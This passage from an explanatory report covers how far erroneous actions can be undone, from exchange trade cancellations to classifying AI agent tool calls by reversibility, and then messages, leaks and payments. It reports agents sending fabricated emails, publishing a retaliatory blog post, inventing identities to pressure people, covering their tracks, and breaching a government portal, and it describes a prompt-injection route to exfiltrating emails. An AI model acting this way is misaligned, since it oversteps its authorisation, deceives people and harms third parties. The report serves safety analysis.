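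Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency. Its staff saw an account filling up with shares at the opening, but could not quickly trace them because the account held positions from several sources. They looked for the cause while the program stayed connected to the market, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would not have reversed any trade, but it was the only step staff could take without knowing the cause. The SEC also noted that an internal system had sent 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

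### Nickel, 8 March 2022

The nickel trades were not errors in this sense. The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the main market for industrial metals, and much of its business is in contracts to deliver metal at a later date. By early 2022 several large traders had promised to deliver nickel at prices fixed in advance. When the price rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, those promises became expensive to keep. The traders rushed to buy contracts that would release them, which pushed the price up further in what is called a short squeeze. The price rose 69% on 7 March and more than doubled the next morning, from just under $50,000 a tonne to $101,365 at 6:08.

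The exchange had price bands, like the US stock exchanges, but its staff suspended them at about 4:49 that morning, when the price had reached about $60,000. Trading continued until 8:15. At 12:05 the exchange announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion in all.

The exchange cancelled the trades mainly because of the cash that members would have had to find by nine o'clock. Its sister company, LME Clear, stands between each buyer and seller and guarantees both sides of the contract. It collects deposits against that risk, called margin, which rise when a member's likely losses rise. The High Court judgment, *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023), traces how fast the demands for margin grew. On 4 March LME Clear asked members for $2.6 billion during the day, a record. On 7 March it asked for about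 $7 billion; three members paid late and two said they were out of cash. On 8 March, at 7 a.m. prices, the demand would have been $19.75 billion. The exchange expected at least five members to default and thought four more might.

Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, had already decided that the market was no longer orderly, because he could find no news that explained the price. At nine o'clock he and at least 24 colleagues met remotely and considered four courses:

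- **Let the trades stand and charge margin at their prices.** This risked the defaults, and everyone who spoke thought that the prices meant nothing.
- **Let them stand but charge margin at the previous day's closing price.** The bill would fall to $750 million. LME Clear refused, because it might then hold too little cash against contracts that it guaranteed.
- **Let them stand at adjusted prices.** The meeting rejected this as unfair, because the parties might not have traded at those prices.
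- **Cancel them.**

The third remedy, adjusting the price, was the one that the four commenters had wanted for US shares. It is weaker in a case like nickel, where neither side had traded by mistake. Both had meant to trade at the recorded price, so an adjusted price would have been a new contract that neither had accepted.

Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had stopped being orderly, so Chamberlain went back to the last time he was sure it had been, the close on Monday 7 March. He cancelled the trades made after that, including those from the first hours after midnight, when the price was still below $60,000. Monday's trades stood, although the price had risen by more than two thirds that day. Someone who had bought in panic at $55,000 on Monday kept the loss, while someone who had bought at $90,000 on Tuesday did not. The cancellation also left in place the large positions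 that had caused the squeeze, and traders who had bought nickel on Tuesday morning to close their short positions owed it again.

Cancelling the trades meant reversing several linked contracts for each one. A fund that is not a member of the exchange sells to a member, the member sells to LME Clear, and LME Clear sells to the buyer's side. The exchange emailed its members files listing the entries they had to make to reverse the contracts. It also postponed deliveries of nickel due the next day.

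Cancelling the trades cost money to those who had sold at the high prices. Elliott, a group of investment funds, and Jane Street, a trading firm, both sued the exchange. Elliott put its lost profit at $456 million, and Jane Street claimed about $15 million.

The sellers had few routes to compensation. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that the exchange has statutory immunity from damages when it acts as a regulator, except for claims under the Human Rights Act. Elliott and Jane Street therefore argued that the exchange had acted unlawfully and had deprived them of their possessions. They said it could not use its cancellation power to save members from default. They also complained that it had heard from only one side. Worried members had been calling Chamberlain since about six that morning, but nobody had consulted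 the sellers. They said an inquiry would have found that a squeeze had driven the price and that the exchange had made the squeeze worse by suspending the price bands.

The High Court ruled for the exchange on every ground in November 2023, and Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024. Tobin and Onstad report in *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* that one of the appeal judges, Stephen Males, called the price movement "a once in a generation event". The Court of Appeal held that the emergency left no time for more consultation than the exchange had offered in its notice suspending trading, and that the exchange had "effectively no choice" but to cancel the trades. The Supreme Court refused Elliott permission to appeal on 29 January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to the LME's *Judicial review* page.

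The Court of Appeal sided with Elliott on one point, holding that its trades were possessions because everyone involved was already committed to them. The High Court had held that they were not, because they had not finished clearing. But Elliott owned the trades subject to the exchange's power to cancel them, so a lawful cancellation did not infringe its rights. Freshfields' summary, *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims* (2024), sets out this reasoning. By accepting the exchange's rules, a trader therefore gives up any claim to compensation for a lawful cancellation, as well as the power to block one.

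### Who ends up paying

Cancelling a trade undoes harm most fully when the other party's gain was a pure windfall. If an investor sells a $40 share for a cent and the buyer has done nothing since, voiding the trade puts both back where they were, and the buyer loses only a gain they had no reason to expect. Once the buyer has hedged the trade or otherwise relied on it, cancelling it shifts part of the seller's loss to the buyer.

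The SEC called breaking a trade the "more extreme step" and reserved it for prices so far from the market that both parties should have suspected an error. A buyer at one cent had reason to suspect one. Someone who sold to Knight at 5% above the usual price did not, and cancelling that sale would only have moved the loss from Knight to the seller. The test fits the first two cases well, although a line at 60% spared many buyers who must have known that something was wrong. It does not fit the nickel case, where the sellers could see that the price was extraordinary but could also see willing buyers. The exchange took their profits to prevent a wave of defaults that might have hurt many more people, including the sellers.

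An exchange that cancelled every bad trade would also give firms less reason to prevent them, which is an argument for leaving some errors uncorrected. In June 2010 Nasdaq settled with 20 firms, at $10,000 each, over weak procedures for preventing erroneous orders and frivolous requests to cancel trades. It told the firms not to use cancellation as a substitute for proper control of their systems.

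Knight's history only partly supports that argument. In October 2011 one of its trading desks left test data in use after a weekend exercise and quoted prices from it on Monday morning, which lost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system that had failed and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send out bad orders, and ten months later one of them did.

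## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

An exchange uses rules about price, time and the number of stocks involved to decide in advance which trades it can void. An AI agent comes with no such rules, so its operator, the person or company that deploys it, has to sort its actions. The operator starts by listing every tool the agent can call and what it would take to undo a call to each one. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) puts this kind of assessment first in its guidance on agents, telling organisations to consider the reversibility of an agent's actions along with their scope and the agent's level of autonomy.

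The list of actions to sort can be long. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to programs, called servers, that offer tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started a random sample of published servers and found that the typical one offered eight tools and the largest 300.

### Five levels

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five levels, from R0 to R4. They also tested the tools used as examples below. Three belong to Git, which records successive versions of a set of files, and two belong to SQLite, a database program.

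| Level | When it applies | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Show the changes waiting to go into the next version | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded prior state, and no outsider has seen the change | Record a new version of the files | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable result at a bounded cost | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
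| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the list of changes waiting to go into the next version | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Run any command that changes a database | Never act alone |

An agent can delete a table it created, but the database doesn't always return to its earlier state, because SQLite may keep a small internal table that it made for automatic numbering. Clearing Git's list of staged changes leaves the files as they are, but if a programmer had picked out only some of the changes in a file, the list may have been the only record of that choice. The database command is at R4 because the tool commits each change before it returns a result, so the agent has no open transaction to abort.

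R4 does not forbid an action. A person can still authorise it, but the agent should not take it on its own.

A level describes what happens if the call works as requested, so it doesn't cover faults in the tool. It also depends on who is acting, because an administrator may be able to restore something that an ordinary user cannot. If a call has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo sets the level. Any call the operator has not classified counts as R4 until someone reviews it.

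Deliberately sending information to outsiders is also R4. Notifications that merely accompany another change do not count. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar emails the guests, the level depends on whether the agent can move the meeting back. This exception keeps the scale usable, since many ordinary changes notify somebody, but it can hide harm. Moving the meeting back does not help a guest who cancelled a flight after reading the email. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

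### Fewer levels, or more

Zhai and colleagues classify actions as Idempotent, Reversible, Compensable or Irreversible, which correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. They have no class for actions that are hard to recover, so if only a help desk can restore a deleted account, the operator has to decide whether the effort is acceptable or prohibitive. They count sent emails as compensable, but the five-level scale puts them at R4.

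"Idempotent" is a misleading name for the safest class. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once:

a(a(W)) = a(W)

Reading a file meets this condition, and Zhai and colleagues use the class for actions like that, which change nothing. But deleting a file meets it too, because a second deletion leaves the file just as gone. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, use deletion as an example of an idempotent operation. An operator who sorted tools by the formula alone would put deletion in the safest class. The condition for having no effect is stricter:

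a(W) = W

Idempotence matters when an agent is deciding whether to retry an action, which is a separate question from whether the action can be undone. If a payment request times out, the agent cannot tell whether the money moved. It can safely send the request again only if the service will treat the repeat as the same payment. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no single scale from reversible to irreversible captures properties like this one, so an operator who expects timeouts should record separately whether each call is safe to repeat.

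Other schemes differ mainly in how finely they divide the actions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses only two classes. A change is reversible if the software running the agent has a recent saved copy of the earlier state (a snapshot) and can restore it without outside help. Everything else is irreversible, which would put the shop's €80 refund in the same class as the leaked contract.

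*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve classes of action, starting with reading data. It treats both releasing a payment and filing a report with a regulator as irreversible, but puts them in separate classes because the filing also has legal effect. The last class covers agents creating other agents or passing on their access rights, which can multiply the actions in every other class.

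Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn the classes into a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse earns close to 1, depending on how confident the person who classified the tool is that it works. A compensation scores less because it loses something:

score = confidence × (1 − loss)

Suppose an agent can cancel a hotel booking for a fee, and the operator sets confidence at 0.95 and the loss at 0.1. The score is 0.855. If the fee rises and the operator sets the loss at 0.2, the score falls to 0.76, below the system's 0.80 threshold for allowing a call. An irreversible action scores zero, and a sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

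The score makes the operator's assumptions easy to inspect and adjust, but every number in it is a person's judgment. Kang and colleagues call the sequence of undo steps behind each score a hypothesis, because finding such a sequence doesn't prove that recovery will succeed.

The number of levels an operator needs depends on how many ways the operator can respond. Two may be enough if the agent can only go ahead or stop and ask. A third is useful if the operator is willing to set a budget for compensable mistakes, and the financial classes suit a bank that has separate teams for payments and filings. More levels also create more boundaries that people can disagree about.

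### Why one tool can have several levels

Many tools are too general for a single label. A database tool may accept any command, from counting rows to deleting every table, so Waghmare and Sufi first give each tool a base level that reflects the worst it can do. Rules then lower the level for particular arguments, the details the agent supplies with a call. For instance, a call to a file-editing tool can be R0 if it only previews a change, even though a call that makes the change is not.

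These rules have to describe a safe form precisely. Checking that a command contains no dangerous word isn't enough. Database commands that begin with SELECT normally just read data, but they can also call a function that deletes rows. An operator can safely lower the level for a short list of known queries, but not for every command that begins with SELECT.

Waghmare and Sufi checked their rules 738 times and got the expected level each time. But they derived the expected levels from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but not that the rules are right.

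The level also depends on things that the call doesn't mention. Suppose an agent deletes a project folder. The command is the same in every row of this table, which applies the five-level definitions to it:

| Setting | Level |
|---|---|
| The software saved a full copy just before the deletion, the agent may restore it, and the folder is private | R1 |
| The newest copy is from the night before, and the owner accepts the known cost of redoing a day's work | R2 |
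| A copy exists, but only the IT department can restore it | R3 |
| The folder held the only copy | R4 |

To lower a deletion from R4 to R1, the operator has to state what the software will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The software must confirm that the copy is saved before the deletion runs. If saving fails, the deletion goes back to R4. If deleting the folder also cuts off a customer's access or sets off an automatic payment, restoring the files does not undo those effects.

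The classification software checks only that the operator has made this declaration and that something has confirmed the copy. It doesn't make the copy or test whether the copy can be restored. Waghmare and Sufi ran separate recovery experiments on a few tools, and one experiment contradicted a level they had assigned.

Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on who controls the storage. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* classes deleting a file from a remote store as irreversible if the software running the agent does not control the store. The company that runs the store may well have a backup, but the agent's operator can't rely on it without an agreement.

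Whether an action can be undone may depend on when the agent takes it. If a booking can be cancelled for free until Friday, making it is reversible on Thursday but costly to undo on Saturday, so a fixed label for the booking tool would be wrong on one of those days. Kang and colleagues class such actions as conditionally reversible. Their system rebuilds its record of the current state at every turn and counts such an action as reversible only if the condition holds at that turn.

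An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give the example of an email search tool, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or calendar entry, and an agent that reads them may fetch private emails and send them out with another tool. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested therefore raises any call that can send data outside to R4 once the agent has read data in that session, unless the operator has approved every destination.

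### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi have published a registry that gives a reversibility level, and a reason for it, for each of 536 tools on 20 servers. They class 333 of the tools (62.1%) as having no effect and 115 (21.5%) as irreversible. The other 88 fall in between: 31 are restorable, 18 compensable and 39 hard to recover.

Most of these tools only read, but more than half of the 203 that change something are at R4. This is partly because the registry records base levels, so a tool that could send a message to a stranger or wipe a database gets R4 even if agents nearly always use it for something milder.

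These percentages do not describe agent tools in general. The 20 servers include well-known reference servers and products from established vendors, and a hand-picked set like that can differ a lot from what people publish. Afsar found that 41.5% of tools in a hand-picked set had no safety hints, which authors can attach to their tools, compared with 58.8% in a random sample. The random sample covers only servers that run on the user's own computer and that started at the first attempt, which was fewer than half of those drawn.

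All the levels in the registry are still drafts. The researchers wrote and checked them with help from AI, then compared them with the tools' own hints and with a review by one of the two authors.

### What the tools' own hints can tell an operator

An MCP tool can carry four yes-or-no safety hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. Any hint the author leaves out defaults to the least safe value, so a tool with no hints is treated as one that may destroy data and deal with the outside world.

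The hints are only as reliable as the server's author. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Software should therefore act on hints only when there is another reason to trust the server, as a company might have for servers it runs itself.

Waghmare and Sufi converted trusted hints into levels as follows:

- A tool that only reads is R0.
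- Any other tool that deals with the outside world is R4.
- A tool that makes changes only within its own system is R3 if they may be destructive and R1 if not.

The comparison was possible for 481 of the 536 tools. The hints gave the same level as the registry for 363 of these and a different one for 118, or about a quarter. The hints' level was more cautious than the registry's for 85 tools and less cautious for 33.

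The differences that matter to an operator are those that change what the agent may do alone. If the agent has to ask a person from R2 upwards, the hints and the registry give different results for 61 tools. Under the hints, the agent would ask for approval for 41 tools that don't need it according to the registry, and would use 20 tools alone that do. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint although the registry classes them as irreversible.

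The hints aren't necessarily wrong in all 118 cases, since the registry is a set of draft judgments and a tool's author may know things about it that an outsider can't see. But no combination of hints produces R2, because none of them covers compensation, so the hints were bound to differ from the registry on all 13 compensable tools in the comparison.

For most tools, the larger problem is that the hints are missing or don't help. Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers reachable over the internet. Only 12.9% of the tools had a usable label for whether their changes were destructive. A quarter had no hints, but that share rises to 47.2% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on each. An operator can use hints to find the tools that probably only read, but has to examine the others individually.

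### A review that does not measure accuracy

For the second comparison, Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the registry and assigned levels to all but two, because he lacked evidence about how those two work. His levels matched the registry's for 75 of the 148 tools (50.7%), and were higher for 67 and lower for six.

This does not show that the registry is right half the time, because AI helped draft the registry and also proposed most of the review's answers. Sufi approved the proposed levels in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Where he agreed with the registry, both may contain the same mistake, and where he disagreed, either could be wrong. At least one proposal was wrong, since it put a browser search tool at R0 although the tool can write its results to a file.

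A single reviewer also can't show whether different people would reach the same answers. Sufi co-wrote the scale, so he knows better than most operators what its levels are meant to cover. Even so, many of the differences came from unsettled questions about the scale, such as who must be able to carry out the recovery and whether a possible outside observer counts.

The sample also affects the match rate. To get enough cases at every level, the researchers included all the restorable and compensable tools but only a tenth of those with no effect. Weighting each level by its share of the registry would give a match rate of about 74%, which is still a measure of agreement, for the same reasons.

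The two comparisons are more useful broken down by level:

| Registry level | Tools in registry | Same level from hints | Same level from reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |

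Agreement is high at both ends of the scale but poor in the middle, where the reviewer moved 30 of the 31 restorable tools to a higher level. An operator who lets agents act alone up to R1 should therefore check every tool at that level, because an agent will use a mislabeled tool without asking anyone. This is a small job, since so few tools are restorable.

A better check would use people who haven't seen the answers. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for the related question of whether a tool is destructive. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run any command. AI models labelled the tools first. Two people then labelled 60 of them without seeing the models' answers and settled their differences by discussion.

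The human raters were sure about 56 of the 60 tools and agreed with the models on 51 of those. Two raters will often agree by chance, especially if most tools belong in one class. The kappa statistic, which corrects for this, was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In all five disagreements, the models called an action destructive when the human raters thought it reversible or harmless. This kind of error is safer than the reverse, though it leads to unnecessary questions for the user.

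This result doesn't carry over to the five-level registry, because deciding whether a tool is destructive is easier than choosing among five levels, and because the people judged tools from a different collection. But the method would work for the registry with two or more reviewers who know the scale but haven't seen the draft answers.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Operators need to know how often agents use the tools in a registry, as well as how many tools there are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Claude read each call with the surrounding instructions and conversation and judged whether the action could be undone. It judged 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. A typical example was an email to a customer.

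Anthropic's rate of irreversible calls is far below the registry's 21.5% because agents do not use all their tools equally. Coding agents, for example, may read and edit files hundreds of times for every message they send. An agent that picked tools from the registry at random would make about 107 irreversible calls in 500, compared with four at Anthropic's rate. Zhai and colleagues estimate how hard a task will be to revise from the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible, which works only if the agent is equally likely to use each tool.

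The 0.8% is a rough figure. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data, so they relied on Claude's labels and checked them against internal data where they could. Irreversible calls are so rare that if Claude had wrongly flagged just one reversible call in 200, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 8,000. Claude may also have missed some irreversible calls, which would make the true share higher.

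The sample has other limits:

- Claude judged each call separately, so the estimate misses harm that builds up over several calls, such as reading a private file and then posting a summary of it.
- The researchers sampled calls, not tasks. Agents that make long runs of calls, as in software work, therefore count for more, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.
- Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Some of the trades and data thefts in the sample were probably tests.
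- All the calls came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents have since taken on more work outside software, including refunds.

Even a share this small adds up over a long task. Suppose each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, whatever the other calls do. The average number in a task of 500 calls is

500 × 0.008 = 4

and the chance that the task has none is

(1 − 0.008)^500 ≈ 0.018

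or under 2%. On the same assumption, a task needs only 87 calls before it is more likely than not to include an irreversible one. If this were how agents behaved, an operator would have to expect irreversible actions in practically every long task.

But real calls are not independent, because the agent's job largely determines which tools it uses. Irreversible calls therefore bunch together in some tasks and are absent from others. In the recorded test runs that Waghmare and Sufi analysed, about 30% of the calls in ordinary banking tasks changed something, compared with 5% in travel tasks. Those figures include reversible changes, but they show how much the mix of calls depends on the task.

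Calls within one task also affect each other. An agent may spend a whole session on a draft and then send it, so the only irreversible call comes at the end. If a payment request times out, the agent may try again and pay twice.

The number of tasks that include an irreversible call depends on how those calls are bunched. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks of 500 calls each, and 0.8% of the 50,000 calls, or 400, are irreversible. If the 400 were spread at random, about two of the tasks would have none. If instead four tasks each send 100 emails and the other 96 only edit files, the average is still four irreversible calls per task, but 96 tasks have none.

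An operator can tell which case is closer to its own by counting the irreversible calls its logs show for each task. In the second case, asking a person before every irreversible call would not affect the 96 file-editing tasks, but it would interrupt each mailing 100 times. If a mailing uses the wrong address list, all 100 emails are wrong.

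## Messages, disclosures, payments and physical acts

The calls that an operator marks as irreversible mostly change something another person controls. Rubrik, a data-security company, sells a "rewind" feature that takes snapshots of files, databases and code and rolls back an agent's changes to them. But Devvret Rishi, who runs the company's AI business, warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. Messages, disclosures, payments and physical acts all end up outside the operator's control.

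### Messages

An email arrives as a copy in a mailbox that the recipient's organisation runs. The sender cannot delete that copy, so recalling an email means asking the recipient's mail system to delete it.

Attempts to recall an email often fail. In 2019, users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, tried to recall 800,000 messages a day and succeeded 40% of the time, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023). The recipient's copy of Outlook had to be open to carry out the deletion, and it could not delete a message that the recipient had read or moved out of the inbox.

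In 2023 Microsoft moved message recall to its servers. The server now intercepts the recall request, which is sent as a special message, and deletes the original from the recipient's mailbox. If the mailbox is unavailable, the server keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) puts the new success rate above 90%, based on use by the company's own employees.

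The new version can also delete messages that the recipient has already read, so some of those successes presumably came too late. Microsoft did not say how many messages were deleted before being read. A warehouse worker who reads the wrong delivery date in an email may still send the van on the wrong day, even if the email is later deleted. The sender has to write again with the right date, which is why Outlook offers to replace the message.

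Message recall can't retrieve copies that a recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, or anything sent to another organisation, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. Microsoft began to relax the last limit in August 2026. An organisation can now let named partners recall messages they sent to its mailboxes, although the feature is off by default (*Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, 2026). The organisation agrees to give its partners power over its records, much as members do for an exchange when they accept its rules. This wouldn't help the shop that emailed a contract to a stranger, because the stranger hasn't agreed to any recall. Holding each email for a few seconds before sending it would help only if someone noticed the mistake in time.

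Agents have already sent many messages that their operators regretted. The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and email accounts. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that in late 2025 its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, and that most contained errors or made-up claims. The charity Heifer International had declined to use a tool the agents built for checking who qualifies for benefits. One agent told the others that the refusal was "social proof" of the tool's worth. Tens of emails later, the agents were claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

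Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. A correction could repair most of the harm, because the claims were false. But the agents kept changing the story, so anyone writing corrections would need to know which version each person received. *Always-On Agents* argues that an agent's outside commitments should stay traceable to the internal record that authorised them. Here, one agent's memory contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof.

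A correction does not help when the only problem with a message is that it was unwanted. On Christmas Day 2025 the Village's agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One of them found the address of Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, in a public record of code changes and sent him a long thank-you note. Pike was furious, and an apology from the agent would have been another unwanted email.

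Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, argues that the agents' factual errors matter less than the decision to let them write to strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time but agreed that the agents should have had different instructions sooner. The operators told them to stop sending unsolicited email. Willison first thought disabling their email accounts would be better, then realised that an agent with a browser could open new ones.

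Public posts are harder to correct because the author doesn't know who read them, and readers who see only the post may have no reason to look for a correction. In February 2026 an agent offered a small code change to Matplotlib, a charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of online commenters sided with the agent, especially where someone had linked to its post and not to his reply.

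The news site Ars Technica then made things worse by printing quotations that Shambaugh never said. Shambaugh records in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the site admitted AI had fabricated them. The site could correct its own article, but not the copies or memories of people who had already read it.

Messages can also mislead other machines. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful programs. An agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and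 later agents found and used them.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first security alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. It then worked with GitHub, where much of this happened, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. Removal alone would have left earlier readers unaware that they had dealt with a machine. When someone publicly challenged one of the agents, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Such edits can make recovery harder, because people need to see what they were told before they can work out what they got wrong.

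### Disclosures

If an agent posts a password publicly, the owner can replace it, and the leaked password becomes useless once the system stops accepting it. A leaked diagnosis can't be replaced because it is a fact about a person.

| What leaked | What the owner can replace | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | The key, often within minutes | Anything an intruder read or changed before then |
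| Bank card number | The card, usually within days | The purchases a thief already saw or made |
| Medical record | Nothing | The whole record |
| Model weights | Nothing | The whole model, which anyone can then modify |

Replacing a leaked password or key also leaves work to do. If an agent leaks a key at 10:00 and the owner replaces it at 10:20, an intruder has had twenty minutes to copy files or create a second account, and the new key doesn't undo either. The owner has to cancel the old key, search the logs for everything done with it in those twenty minutes, and cancel any access the intruder created.

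Agents complicate this because they have access to other people's accounts. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, the founder of an investment firm let Instinct, an AI personal assistant, use her email account, then disconnected it after it sent a harmless message without asking her. The developer later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) adds that the assistant kept reading inboxes after users had revoked its access. That would be more serious, but the evidence is weak because an AI system wrote the OECD's summary.

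A user in that position should cancel the access at the email provider, not only in the assistant's settings, because the provider decides whether to accept the key. Cancelling access does not delete the emails that the assistant has already copied. *Always-On Agents* points out that information from a deleted record can remain in something the agent derived from it and stored, such as a summary. A company that promises to delete a leaked document therefore has to find and delete the summaries as well.

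Once leaked medical records have spread, little can be done to make them private again. In 2020 an extortionist threatened to publish therapy notes stolen from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics with tens of thousands of patients. He demanded money from the company and then from individual patients, and he published some of the notes. Vastaamo went bankrupt, and a court later convicted him, but the conviction did not make the notes secret again. Paying him could not guarantee that a patient's notes would stay private.

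People affected by a disclosure can still partly protect themselves if someone tells them about it, for example by watching for fraud or warning their families. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breaches in August but told the authorities only in September, through a general email address, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The delay left anyone affected with much less time to protect themselves.

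Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not reach individual medical records. If they had, the delay in disclosing the breach would have mattered far more, because patients would not have known for almost three months that a stranger might know their medical history. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it had handled its response badly. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach.

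Like medical records, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, cannot reliably be withdrawn once they are public. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. About a week later someone posted a link to them on an internet forum, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, a system in which each downloader can pass on copies to others. Meta could ask websites to take down copies, but it could not find every private computer that held one.

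A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a dangerous fault for every user at once. Once the weights have been leaked or deliberately released, a corrected version reaches only the people who install it, and anyone who wants the fault can keep the old version. Deciding to release weights therefore needs more care than deciding to offer the same model as a service, even if the model is equally safe either way on the first day.

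### Payments

Money is easier to replace than a secret, since one dollar is as good as another. Whether a payer can get it back depends on the rules of the payment system. The table shows the usual rules in the United States.

| Payment | Who can take the money back | Time limit | Must the recipient agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The payer's bank, on accepted grounds such as fraud or goods that never arrived | Usually 120 days | No, but the seller can contest it |
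| Bank debit, which the payee collects | The payer's bank, if the payer did not authorise it | About 60 days for consumers, two banking days for businesses | No |
| Routine bank credit, such as wages | The sender, if it paid twice or got the amount or recipient wrong | Five banking days | No, but the attempt fails if the account is empty |
| Wire transfer | The recipient's bank, if it is willing | No fixed limit | Usually |
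| Blockchain transfer | Only the recipient | None | Yes |

Card payments by an agent are less safe than they look, because card rules mainly protect buyers from sellers and thieves. If an agent orders 100 lamps when its owner wanted one, and the shop delivers 100 lamps, the shop has done nothing wrong, so the owner has to rely on its returns policy.

The owner might argue instead that nobody authorised the purchase, but US rules on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts make that difficult. They generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rules were written for people, such as a relative with a borrowed card, and it isn't settled how they apply to a program. If an owner gives an agent full access to an account, the bank might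 not refund the agent's mistakes.

Bank debits give the payer more protection because the payee starts the transaction. In the euro area, a consumer can reclaim an ordinary direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. This helps a customer whom a company's billing agent has charged twice, but not a company whose own agent has sent money to the wrong person, because that payment is a credit transfer.

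The sender of a routine credit has five banking days to send a reversal. The recipient doesn't have to consent, but the reversal can only take money that is still in the account. A company that pays the wrong supplier on Monday and notices on Tuesday may get everything back. If it notices two weeks later, it has to ask the supplier to return the money.

Wire transfers are faster and harder to reverse. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the sender can cancel only with that bank's agreement, and only for certain mistakes, such as a duplicate payment. Banks are reluctant to take money from a customer's account at another bank's request, so they usually ask the customer first.

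Recovering a mistaken payment can take years. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Its staff chose the wrong settings in its payment software, three people approved the transaction, and the software sent about $900 million. Some lenders returned their money, but others kept about $500 million that Revlon owed them on a loan not yet due. A court sided with those lenders in 2021, and an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, more than two years after the transfer. Citibank knew who had the money and, unlike most senders of a mistaken payment, could afford to sue.

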